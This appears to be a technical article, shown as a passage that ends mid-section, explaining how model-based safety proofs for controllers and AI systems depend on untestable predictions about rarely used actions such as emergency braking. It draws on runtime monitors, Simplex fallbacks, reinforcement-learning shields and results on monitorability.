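# Untestable counterfactual assumptions behind model-based safety proofs

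## What does a model-based safety proof assume?

A model-based safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will not cause harm, provided that a particular description of its surroundings is correct. Engineers have written such proofs for train controllers, cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and operating-system kernels, and some AI researchers now want them for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic. The description, called a *world model*, predicts what follows each action in each situation. People may write it by hand, or a machine may learn it from data.

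Many of those predictions concern things the system does every day, and ordinary records will soon show if any are wrong. Others concern actions the system never takes, such as an emergency stop that nobody has yet needed. The proof may depend just as heavily on these predictions, although records of normal operation contain no examples of the actions.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general statement of the approach. It defines an AI system as guaranteed safe if the system has a quantitative guarantee produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification,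 using the world model in place of reality, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. At best, the certificate is a formal proof that no violation can occur. It can also be a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges as the computation runs longer. The world model must also cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards admitting too many possibilities.

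A verifier without a world model could still check relations between a controller's inputs and outputs, for example that the controller sends a braking signal whenever a sensor reports an obstacle. But whether the vehicle then stops in time depends on the brakes, tyres and road, so verifying a specification that forbids collisions requires a model of them.

An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. Let S be the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The system's *policy* π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes one state and one action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. (Designers may be unable to settle on one distribution, so the model returns a set and the verifier can check them all.)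 A specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and a verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system is guaranteed safe when the result lies in a permissible range.

The world model in this definition is a function on S × A, so it has an entry for every pair of state and action. It has one for an emergency stop at full speed even if π would never select that action, and nothing in the model distinguishes that entry from those confirmed by daily experience. The finished system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, which does not include the actual world.

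How far to trust m depends on where it came from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank sources by the safety they would give if they worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still. Engineers can sometimes write an adequate model by hand, as they have for aircraft and self-driving cars. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines may have to learn the model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that learn a world model while they act and submit it to a verifier throughout. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction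 and says they remain hard to construct.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, has run a programme on these lines since mid-2024. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme (May 2026), reports that it has moved £18 million from machine-learning work to mathematical tools. The thesis also says that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind a verifying "gatekeeper" now looks less likely than it did in 2024. The programme still aims for guarantees relative to a formal model.

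### Safe relative to the model

A safety proof holds only relative to a formal model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways in which software can pass its checks and still fail. The checks may miss a case that breaks the written requirements, the requirements may fail to capture what people wanted, or the model of the environment may differ from the environment itself, a mismatch the paper calls the model gap. A sound formal proof rules out missed cases because it covers every execution the model admits, but it cannot correct the requirements or the model. For instance, a proof that a storage program never loses data in a crash may assume that the disk has saved a block when it reports having done so. If the disk reports too early, a crash can lose data even though the proof is valid.

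*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) credits Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) with the general point that a proof connects a system with a model but does not connect that model with the world. For guaranteed safe AI, *Epistemic Traps* (2026) concludes that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model is wrong in a relevant respect.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the dependence, and reply to sceptics that every safety method rests on some beliefs about the world. They add that it must be possible to query a world model about what would happen in the world after a given output from the AI, and that the model, or its relevant aspects, should be open to auditing or monitoring at run time. A *monitor* is a program that checks the system while it runs and raises an alarm when events contradict a stated property or assumption. In their sketch of a self-driving car, monitors check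 whether the assumptions behind the world model still hold, and a *fallback*, an action or controller kept in reserve, takes over if they do not. Ammann's programme includes the same sort of monitoring, which compares incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment.

A query may concern any output the system could give, but a monitor observes only what followed the outputs the system actually gave. Formal results on monitorability state precisely what a monitor can refute from those observations.

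### What would happen, and what would have happened

A *run*, or trace, is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one period of operation, such as one morning's driving. A claim is *on-policy* if it concerns actions the system's policy takes, and *off-policy* if it concerns actions the policy does not take. An *untried action* is one the policy never takes in a given situation, even if the system takes it in other situations. For example, hard braking on ice is an untried action for a car that brakes hard only on dry tarmac.

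An *interventional claim* says what would happen if someone imposed an action, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it. An example is "If the emergency brake came on now, the car would stop within 25 metres." The theory of causal models, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise in another appendix, makes the "regardless" part precise. A causal model has a variable for each relevant quantity, and equations that determine variables from their causes. To intervene is to replace one variable's equation with a chosen value. The variable's causes stay as they were, while the remaining equations determine how its effects change. Imposing an emergency stop thus changes the car's speed and whatever depends on it, but not the road, the weather or the driver's reasons.

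A *counterfactual claim*, in the strict sense, says how one particular past case would have gone under a different action. An example is "When the car stopped behind the van on Tuesday morning, an emergency stop would have brought it to rest 75 metres sooner." Its truth depends on the condition of that stretch of road and those tyres at that moment, and nobody can repeat that moment. Writers often use "counterfactual" loosely for both sorts of claim.

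Safety proofs can involve both interventional and counterfactual queries. A designer who asks a world model what effect an output would have is making an interventional query. Specifications may also contain counterfactual queries. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. The definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point also depends on whether some other event would have led to a better outcome.

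### A vehicle that always brakes gently

Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a level road. Its policy brakes gently, at 2 m/s², whenever it has to stop. The vehicle also has an emergency brake, which it has never used. Under the specification, the vehicle must never reach an obstacle while still moving. In the world model, the emergency brake slows the vehicle at 8 m/s².

A vehicle that slows at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/2a. At v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², that distance is 25 m. The proof concludes that the vehicle can stop before reaching a stationary obstacle if the road ahead is clear for at least 25 m. This example ignores reaction time. A one-second delay would add 20 m to every stopping distance at this speed, without changing the differences between them.

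Suppose the road is more slippery than in the model, so the tyres can slow the vehicle at no more than 4 m/s². An emergency stop then takes 50 m. If an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, the vehicle should stop with 5 m to spare according to the proof, but it hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

| | According to the model | On the actual road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle stop: rate | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
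| Gentle stop: distance and time | 100 m, 10 s | 100 m, 10 s |
| Emergency stop: rate | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Emergency stop: distance and time | 25 m, 2.5 s | 50 m, 5 s |

Gentle stops do not reveal this. On the simplest account of tyres, the vehicle slows at the rate the controller demands until the demand exceeds what the road can supply. If the controller demands 2, the vehicle slows at 2 whether the road can supply 8 or 4, so even a thousand gentle stops leave the same records in both cases. A monitor that compares each stop with the world model's prediction finds agreement every time, although the model is wrong by a factor of two about the number on which the proof depends. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone.

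Better physics would not help by itself, because v²/2a holds on both roads and the laws of motion do not supply the value of a. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly remark that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

The example simplifies real proofs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a proof about a train that must stop before a point e on the track. At each control cycle the train either accelerates or brakes, and braking in the model means having acceleration −B. The proof shows that x + v²/2B never exceeds e, where x is the train's position. It assumes that a command to brake at rate B produces braking at rate B, an assumption the paper later relaxes.

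In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) describe a car design close to the example. An everyday controller, which may use any algorithm, brakes within comfort limits. A safety controller overrides it with maximum braking when the distance to a critical point becomes too short. Their first proof, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, requires a remaining distance of at least v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its maximum braking rate. They write that the validity of such proofs in a deployed car depends heavily on the validity of the model, and they mention the assumption that the car accurately follows the requested acceleration. A designer can avoid relying on the car's own emergency brake, but only by relying on something else. Under the single-lane rule in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022),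 the car behind needs only comfortable braking, but the safe distance also depends on an assumed emergency braking rate for the car in front.

The example assumes that gentle braking gives no clue to the grip in reserve, which is close to realistic. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) states that friction potential can generally be observed only at the limits of tyre grip, so its mapping method discards all data in which the tyres slip less than a set threshold. Light braking does give a very weak clue, because tyres slip a little even then, and how much they slip for a given force varies with the road surface. But estimates of this "slip-slope" tend to be noisy, the slope does not always track friction from one surface to another, and most methods do not rely on it.

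Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show the effect in simulation in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*. They ran an estimator on a car that crossed changing road surfaces with only ordinary driver inputs. It soon estimated the friction in use well, but its estimate of the maximum available friction, which emergency braking needs, stayed poor, and the uncertainty did not shrink. They note that an overestimate leads to collision, because the controller relies on more deceleration than the road can provide. Cameras help only partly, because the maximum friction coefficient of a wet road can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, according to the same paper. The two roads in the example have coefficients of about 0.8 and 0.4, so a camera that correctly reported "wet" would not rule out either one.

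The same problem arises beyond braking. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that has trained in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as high-reward. The robot's learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never seen there make the route dangerous. The robot may soon take the shortcut and meet a forklift, which would expose the error. The vehicle, however, keeps braking gently. If all its runs fit a limit of 8 m/s² and a limit of 4 m/s² equally well, no one can tell from them which limit is true before an obstacle appears.

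## Where does a safety proof rely on actions the system never takes?

One could object that the unknown limit often does not matter. If the vehicle brakes gently all day and nothing appears in front of it, the day is safe whatever the emergency brake would have done. For the proof to cover that day's driving, the model only has to be right about that day's driving. This is a good objection, and a theorem supports it.

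### A proof that covers one run

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, proved the theorem and wrote software that derives suitable monitors from a verified model. Their running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets the flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. In the model, the level then changes at exactly the rate f. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

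−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The upper limit prevents an overflow because, at a flow of (m − x)/ε, the water takes ε seconds to rise by the remaining m − x, and the controller has acted again by then.

In the first step, before the tank operates, a theorem prover proves a formula of the form φ → [α\*]ψ. Here α is one cycle of control and flow, the star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". For the tank, φ requires the level to start between 0 and m, and ψ requires it to be in that range afterwards. The proof works by induction on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every cycle and implies safety.

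The controller in the real tank may be any program, even an unverified one. Before each command reaches the valves, a *controller monitor* checks it against the inequality above. If the command fails the check, a fail-safe action replaces it.

At the next measurement, a *model monitor* compares the new level x⁺ with the old level x. It checks that the flow was permissible, that the elapsed time t was at most ε, that neither level is negative, and that x⁺ = x + f·t. The software derives the formula for these checks from the model and proves that it is sufficient, so the monitor only has to do arithmetic while the tank runs. A practical version allows some slack for sensor errors and small disturbances. Mitsch and Platzer also generated monitors for models of cruise control, European train control and a ground robot.

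Now suppose the starting state satisfies φ and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor. Each pair is then a step that the model allows, and the steps joined end to end form a run of the model. The offline proof covers every run of the model, so the latest state is safe.

This argument uses only the flows that the controller chose. The model could be very wrong about draining, and the proof would still apply to a run in which the tank only filled. The monitor soon detects errors about everyday behaviour. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball that loses no speed when it hits the ground. The model has a valid safety proof, but any real ball violates the monitor derived from the model, because real balls bounce less high each time.

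The objection is correct about a finished run, but the recorded water levels already show whether that run was safe. People want a proof because of what might happen in the next few seconds. Mitsch and Platzer reject the simplest monitor, which would only check whether the tank has overflowed, because its alarm would come too late. They want a guarantee, before any overflow, that the tank will remain safe while it complies with the model and that a fail-safe action will rescue it if it stops complying. That action may well be one that never occurs in everyday operation.

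### The fallback

The usual design for such a rescue is the *Simplex architecture*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller for everyday use, a high-assurance controller as backup, and a decision module that switches to the backup when the everyday controller might cause harm. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues treat each of the everyday controller's decisions as an untrusted suggestion. Their robot brakes at the maximum rate if the suggestion is not known to be safe.

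Simplex is attractive because only the monitor and the fallback are critical to safety, and both can be much simpler than the everyday controller. This matters even more when the everyday controller is a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore bases its whole scheme for protecting such systems at run time on Simplex. But the design also makes the safety argument depend more on the action that the system takes least often.

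ModelPlex takes its fail-safe action from the verified controller in the model. How reassuring this is depends on what triggered the action, as a simulation of the tank shows. The controller acted every two seconds, and the maximum level was 1. At 4 seconds it commanded too much inflow, so the controller monitor rejected the command and the fail-safe action drained the tank instead. From 12 seconds, water entered at the commanded rate plus 1/20. The model monitor could detect this only at 14 seconds, when the level was already 0.1 higher than predicted. The fail-safe action still kept the tank safe because the disturbance was small enough, as Mitsch and Platzer note.

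*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to uncertain sensors and actuators and proves a separate theorem for each type of alarm. A *control violation* is a command the verified controller would not have given. The monitor catches it before it has any physical effect, and the first theorem shows that the fallback then preserves the invariant.

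A *model violation* is a physical change that the model does not admit. Suppose the system is in state μ at one measurement and ν at the next, and the step between them violates the model. According to the second theorem, the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had started at μ. But the alarm comes at ν, when the fallback can no longer start at μ, because there is "no way of reverting time" in a physical system, as the paper puts it.

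Both theorems also assume that the physical system follows the model while the fallback is acting. After a control violation, the run contains no evidence against that assumption, but a model violation means that the physical system has just departed from the model. The system then responds with a fallback action whose effect the designers predicted using that same model.

Mitsch and Platzer write in their 2016 paper that no safety guarantee would be possible if the real system could be arbitrarily far from the model, so they assume a limit δ on the deviation. A third monitor, the *prediction monitor*, checks before each command that the invariant would hold until the next cycle even under the worst permitted deviation. For the tank, when the true flow may differ from the commanded flow by up to δ, the command must satisfy x + (f + δ)ε ≤ m. At a level of 0.8, with ε = 2 and δ = 1/20, the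 highest permissible inflow drops from 0.1 to 0.05. Without a limit on the deviation, the monitors still detect deviations at each measurement, but the fail-safe action is only a best effort.

The limit δ must also hold for the fail-safe action, which ordinary records may not cover. For example, a tank's drain might have rusted shut without anyone noticing, because everyday operation has only ever filled the tank or held it level. Years of records could support a δ of 1/20. If a leaking inlet then adds slightly more than that, the model monitor raises the alarm, and the fail-safe action closes the inlet and tries to open the drain. The model predicts that the level will fall at a rate of 1, but it keeps rising at about 1/20. The prediction is therefore off by about 1.05, or 21 times δ.

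An alarm does not refute the whole model. A leaking inlet, for example, is no evidence about the drain. Designers who use Simplex generally assume that someone has verified the fallback by other means. But sometimes one cause both triggers the alarm and weakens the fallback. Ice can make a car deviate from its model and also lengthen the emergency stop. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires a safety case to contain more than a Simplex diagram. The case must analyse shared sensors, power supplies and failure modes, verify that the switch happens early enough, and show that the fallback can keep the system within its safe states.

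There is also some evidence that a model's good fit in gentle operation does not carry over to harsher actions, and full braking is about as harsh an action as a ground robot can take. Bohrer and colleagues tested their monitors on a simulated vehicle and found that more aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often.

### Escapes held in reserve

The invariant for a moving vehicle usually includes the claim that the vehicle could still stop in time from its present state. That claim has to hold at every moment of a journey, including when no alarm sounds and the vehicle does not stop.

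Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified the distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for two cars in one lane. The car behind may drive freely within its limits while its distance is at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c.

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is the minimum braking rate it will achieve in an evasive manoeuvre, and c is the front car's maximum braking rate. If the distance is too short, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b.

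If both speeds are 20 m/s, ρ is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and c is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 56.5 m. If the rear car can achieve only 3 m/s², it needs about 77 m. At 60 m it would satisfy the rule but still crash in the worst case the rule is meant to cover. A driver who always stays farther back never performs the braking manoeuvre, and so collects no data about b. The designer could instead set b at 2 m/s², which everyday stops confirm the car can achieve, but the safe distance would grow to 117 m.

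Some proofs explicitly account for what others could do to avoid a collision. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues first prove "passive safety", meaning that the robot has always stopped before any collision. A robot could satisfy this by stopping directly in the path of a forklift. They therefore also prove a stronger property, which requires the robot to leave a moving obstacle enough room to stop.

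This second proof needs a lower limit on the obstacle's braking power and an upper limit on its reaction time. It also combines two kinds of claim: the robot must be able to stop whatever it does, and there must be at least one course of events in which the obstacle stops too. Records can hardly refute the second claim, because a collision shows only that one course of events failed. The robot's designers also cannot make the forklift brake hard.

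### Blocked actions

A *shield* uses predictions about untried actions more directly. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trying actions. The shield removes actions that a model predicts are too dangerous and lets the agent choose among the rest. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) calls shielding a counterpart to Simplex.

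Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical rule. In the model, action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Let p(s′) be the highest probability, over all policies, of staying safe from s′ for a fixed number of further steps. The shield permits a if

Σ T(s, a, s′) · p(s′) ≥ 1 − θ,

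where the sum runs over all next states s′ and θ is the tolerated risk. If no action passes, the shield permits only those close to the safest one available.

The rule depends on untried actions in two ways. To block an action, the shield must predict what the action would do. To permit one, it needs p(s′), which depends on the best possible continuation, and the agent may have rarely or never followed that continuation.

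For example, suppose θ is 0.002 and an action leads to a harmless state 99 times in 100 and otherwise to a skid. According to the model, steering out of the skid succeeds 9 times in 10. The predicted safety is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, so the shield permits the action. If steering out really works only half the time, the true safety is 0.995 and the shield should have blocked the action. Yet an agent that takes the action fifty times has about a 60 per cent chance of never skidding.

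Software can apply such a rule to a whole model in advance. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every state-action pair, for instance on a slippery grid beside lava, and masks the dangerous actions throughout training, so the agent never executes them. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the numbers in the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that single best estimates learned from data contain statistical errors that compromise the guarantee, so its method accounts for every model that fits the data within a stated confidence level.

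### Controllers that change after deployment

A later controller may routinely take actions that the current one never takes, and designers often want one proof to cover both. The tank's proof applies to every controller that respects the flow limits, including ones nobody has written yet. Bohrer and colleagues recommend their monitor partly because engineers can keep it when the control software changes.

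Suppose the first controller never uses more than half the permitted inflow. Mitsch and Platzer mention such a cautious controller as one the proof covers. Its records contain no data on the upper half of the range, where the supply pipe might surge. The controller is then updated to fill the tank as fast as the rule allows. The controller monitor accepts the new commands because the verified model permits them, and the engineers need no new proof. They get their first evidence about those flows when the updated controller uses them.

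### Which errors come to light

A prediction about an action can be wrong in either direction. Whether anyone finds out depends on what the system does because of it.

| Mistaken prediction | What the system does | How the error comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unsafe", about a blocked action | Never takes the action | It does not |
| "Safe", about an action in use | Takes the action regularly | A monitor's alarm or an accident |
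| "Safe", about an action that only a later controller uses | Takes it after the update | An alarm or an accident after the update |
| "Safe", about an unused fallback | Holds it in reserve | The emergency that calls for it |

Needless blocking is a practical problem for shields that adapt. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities while the agent learns, and recompute the shield as data accumulate. They describe an action whose risk is known only to lie between 10 and 30 per cent, in an application that tolerates 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action. If the true risk is 12 per cent, the shield prevents the trials that would eventually show it. In the extreme, they warn, an overcautious shield can stop all exploration. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and permits the action, which produces the missing data but exposes the agent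 to a risk that may be as high as 30 per cent.

If a model wrongly rates an action as safe and the system uses that action every day, the error usually comes to light. If the model puts the chance of an accident at one in 10,000 uses and the true chance is one in 100, the first accident will come after about 100 uses on average. This is a harmful way to find the error, but a monitor may catch it earlier if the action also has visible effects that the model mispredicts.

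Everyday operation doesn't reveal whether a designer has underestimated or overestimated a fallback that is never used. Underestimating the emergency brake's power makes the vehicle keep longer distances than it needs, while overestimating it makes those distances too short. Improving the everyday controller makes emergencies rarer, but it also delays the discovery of either mistake. If a vehicle needs its emergency brake once in ten years and nobody tests the brake in the meantime, a wrong braking rate can stay in the proof for ten years.

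## What can a monitor refute from the runs it sees?

A better monitor would not have found the wrong braking rate any sooner, because the claims a finite record can refute do not depend on the program that analyses it. Results from *runtime verification*, the study of how to check a system by watching it run, establish which claims these are.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A vehicle or a server has no natural last step, so the theory treats a complete run as infinite. A *property* is then the set of infinite runs that meet some requirement. A monitor sees only the beginning of a run, called a *prefix*, so its verdict must be based on that.

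*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) sets out the usual three verdicts. The monitor outputs "false" if every possible continuation of the observed prefix violates the property, "true" if every one satisfies it, and "?" otherwise. A prefix that gives "false" is called *bad*, and one that gives "true" is called *good*. The "false" and "true" verdicts are permanent because they already cover every continuation.

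A run that contains a collision is a bad prefix for the property "the vehicle never reaches an obstacle while still moving", because nothing that happens later can undo the collision. No finite run is a good prefix, because a collision could still happen in the next second, even after a million kilometres without one. A finite run can therefore violate an "always" property but never confirm it. The reverse holds for "eventually" properties, and for some properties a finite run can do neither.

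| Property | Can a finite run violate it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The vehicle always keeps clear of obstacles" | Yes | No |
| "The vehicle eventually reaches the depot" | No | Yes |
| "The vehicle moves off within its first ten time steps" | Yes | Yes |
| "The vehicle returns to the depot again and again, forever" | No | No |

The claim "after emergency braking the car stops" says only that the car eventually stops, so a monitor can't refute it. A car that is still rolling after an hour might stop in the next minute. A monitor can refute the claim once it includes a limit, such as 25 metres. According to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), the first work on which properties with time limits a monitor can handle appeared in 2025.

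Researchers use several competing definitions of "monitorable" (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026, *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*). *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) ranks the definitions by what they require of the monitor. If the monitor only has to avoid wrong verdicts, every property is monitorable, because a monitor that always outputs "?" is never wrong. A stricter definition is more useful for refutation. A property is *monitorable for violations* if some monitor raises no false alarms and catches every run that violates the property. "Always keeps clear of obstacles" is one such property.

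Camerlo and Dagnino (2026) point out in *The complexity of being monitorable* that even a correct verdict holds only for the runs the monitor has observed. The verdict also depends on an accurate record, but Ferguson and colleagues mention that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order.

### Monitoring under an assumption

Under the definitions above, every continuation counts as possible. A designer with a world model can rule many of them out, and a monitor that ignores those can often reach a verdict earlier.

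*Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Sarac, 2020) gives the example "an acknowledgement eventually follows every request". No finite prefix of a run can prove or refute this property, because a missing acknowledgement could still arrive and a new request could still go unanswered. But suppose the designer knows that once the system receives two requests without an acknowledgement in between, it will never acknowledge anything again. A monitor that sees two such requests can then refute the property.

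Because the assumption may be false, the monitors in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) also check whether the run follows the assumed model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) does the same for properties with time limits. Its monitor has a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that fit no run the assumption allows. ModelPlex's model monitor, which compared successive water levels in the tank, makes a similar check.

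One example from the 2024 paper uses two abstract events, here called a self-test and an internal fault. The property requires a self-test within the first 10 minutes and no fault within the first 20. Without an assumption, a monitor cannot output "true" until the 20 minutes are over. If we assume that no fault occurs in the first minute or within ten minutes after any self-test, a monitor that sees self-tests at minutes 0 and 10 can output "true" at minute 10, even if it cannot see faults.

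If a monitor can see faults, a fault at minute 15 contradicts the assumption and produces the out-of-model verdict. A monitor that cannot see faults outputs the same "true" at minute 10, but its verdict depends on an assumption that no sequence of self-tests could ever contradict.

### What a system could do

All these properties describe a single run. A safety proof may also need a claim about what the system *could* do, for instance that the vehicle could still stop from its present state. Logicians call such claims *branching-time* properties because they concern a tree of possible runs, and the recorded run is one path in that tree.

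Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, study what monitors can do with such properties. Their logic has two basic operators, or modalities:

- [a]φ means "after every a, φ holds". Wherever action a may lead, φ is true there.
- ⟨a⟩φ means "some a is possible after which φ holds".

As a special case, [a]false means that a is impossible, since "false" holds nowhere. Similarly, ⟨a⟩true means that a is possible.

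Achilleos and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that these properties are monitorable for violations from one run exactly when they can be written in *sHML*, a fragment of the logic. This fragment contains "true", "false", "after every a", "and", and an operator for conditions that must hold forever. It leaves out "some a is possible", "or", and the operator for "eventually".

Their example of a server shows the problem with "or". The server can receive a query, service a query, allocate memory or close the connection. The property "every interaction starts with a receive" is in sHML because it rules out each of servicing, allocating and closing as a first action. One run that starts with a close refutes it.

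The property "a server that can receive cannot also close" is equivalent to "receiving is impossible or closing is impossible". A run that starts with a receive refutes only the first half, and a run that starts with a close refutes only the second. No run can start with both, so a single run cannot refute the property, but two runs from the same starting state, one of each kind, together can.

Sometimes even two runs are not enough. Consider "after any receive, a server that can service the query cannot allocate memory". Suppose that in one run the server receives and then services, and in another it receives and then allocates. It may seem that the server could do either after a receive, which would violate the property. But a receive might not always lead to the same internal state. Compare two servers:

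- After a receive, the first server enters either a state where it can only service or a state where it can only allocate. It satisfies the property.
- After a receive, the second server enters either a state where it can do both or a state where it can only service. It violates the property.

Both servers can produce exactly the same runs, so no number of runs can distinguish them. This problem does not arise if receiving is *deterministic*, meaning that from a given state it always leads to equivalent states. Achilleos and colleagues prove that, in general, a monitor that can combine several runs can handle an "or" if every action before it is deterministic. If the system's internal steps are also deterministic, properties with this kind of "or" are the only ones the monitor gains by combining runs.

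A monitor cannot refute "some a is possible" from any finite set of runs, though one run that starts with a is enough to confirm it. Suppose a monitor rejects a system that cannot do a, based on a finite set of runs. A second system that can do everything the first can, and can also do a, could have produced the same runs. The monitor would reject the second system too, and that rejection would be wrong. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) contains a related example in which a run starts with b, and nothing later in the run can show whether a was possible at the start.

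### Refutable under which policy?

These results are about software, and applying them to safety proofs is an inference.

The claim "after emergency braking from 20 m/s, the car stops within 25 metres" has the form "after every a" and belongs to sHML, so one run could refute it. For example, the car might still be rolling 26 metres after the emergency brake was applied at that speed. On the slippery road of the earlier example, where an emergency stop from 20 m/s takes 50 metres, every such stop would refute the claim. The vehicle that always brakes gently never makes an emergency stop, so none of its runs can refute it.

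Refutability therefore depends on the policy as well as on the claim's logical form. A claim is *refutable relative to a policy* if, were the claim false, the policy could produce a run that refutes it. The 25-metre claim is refutable relative to a policy that sometimes uses the emergency brake, but not relative to the gentle policy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only requires a monitor to catch violations through runs that the system can produce. If "the system" means the car alone, under any command, those runs include emergency stops. If it means the car together with its gentle policy, emergency stops never happen, so "after every emergency stop, φ holds" is vacuously true. The safety proof needs the claim to hold for the car alone, but the monitor observes the car and the policy together.

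A monitor's log can make an untested claim look tested. When a property concerns a single run, logicians usually count "after a, φ holds" as true of any run that doesn't begin with a. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) therefore constructs a monitor that outputs "yes" as soon as the first action is something other than a. An engineer who finds a thousand such verdicts for the 25-metre claim might take them for a thousand successful tests, when they actually record a thousand runs that didn't begin with hard braking.

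Henzinger and Sarac give a formal parallel with the property that a never occurs and that, from some point on, only c occurs. If every run is possible, the property is monitorable, because any prefix could continue with an a, which would refute it. If we assume that a never occurs, no verdict is possible, because any prefix could continue with c forever, which satisfies the property, or with b forever, which violates it. The added assumption rules out every prefix that would have led to a verdict. Similarly, if a policy never brakes hard, the monitor never sees a run that would reveal a weak brake.

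The claim "a safe escape exists" is harder to refute because it has the form "some a is possible", like the forklift claim in the previous section. A crash shows only that one attempt failed, so no single run can refute the claim, whatever the policy.

Several runs could together refute a claim that an escape existed, under strong conditions. Suppose a car can only brake, steer left or steer right, and each manoeuvre always has the same result from the same state. Three crashes from one state, one for each manoeuvre, would then show that no escape existed. An engineer can restart a server in the same state but cannot return a car to the same patch of ice with the same tyre temperature, so driving runs that look alike in the records may have started from different states.

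Designers can make the assumption refutable by naming the escape manoeuvre. They can replace "some manoeuvre would avoid the obstacle" with the stronger claim "emergency braking would stop the car in time", which has the form "after every a" and is refuted by one failed emergency stop. Proofs about cars often do this already. For example, the rule for two cars in one lane specifies a minimum braking rate. But the claim remains untested if the gentle policy never uses emergency braking.

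| Claim | Runs needed to refute it | Can the gentle policy produce them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Gentle braking stops the car within 100 metres" | One | Yes |
| "Emergency braking stops the car within 25 metres" | One | No |
| "Some manoeuvre would avoid the obstacle" | Never just one; one for each manoeuvre if all start from the same state and are deterministic | No |

### Splitting an assumption into parts

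Engineers can still monitor some of a proof's assumptions during everyday runs. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) start from a proof that a system with a neural-network controller is safe under some assumption A. A is usually too complicated to monitor as a whole, so they look for a *monitorable decomposition*, a set of smaller assumptions that together imply A, each with its own monitor.

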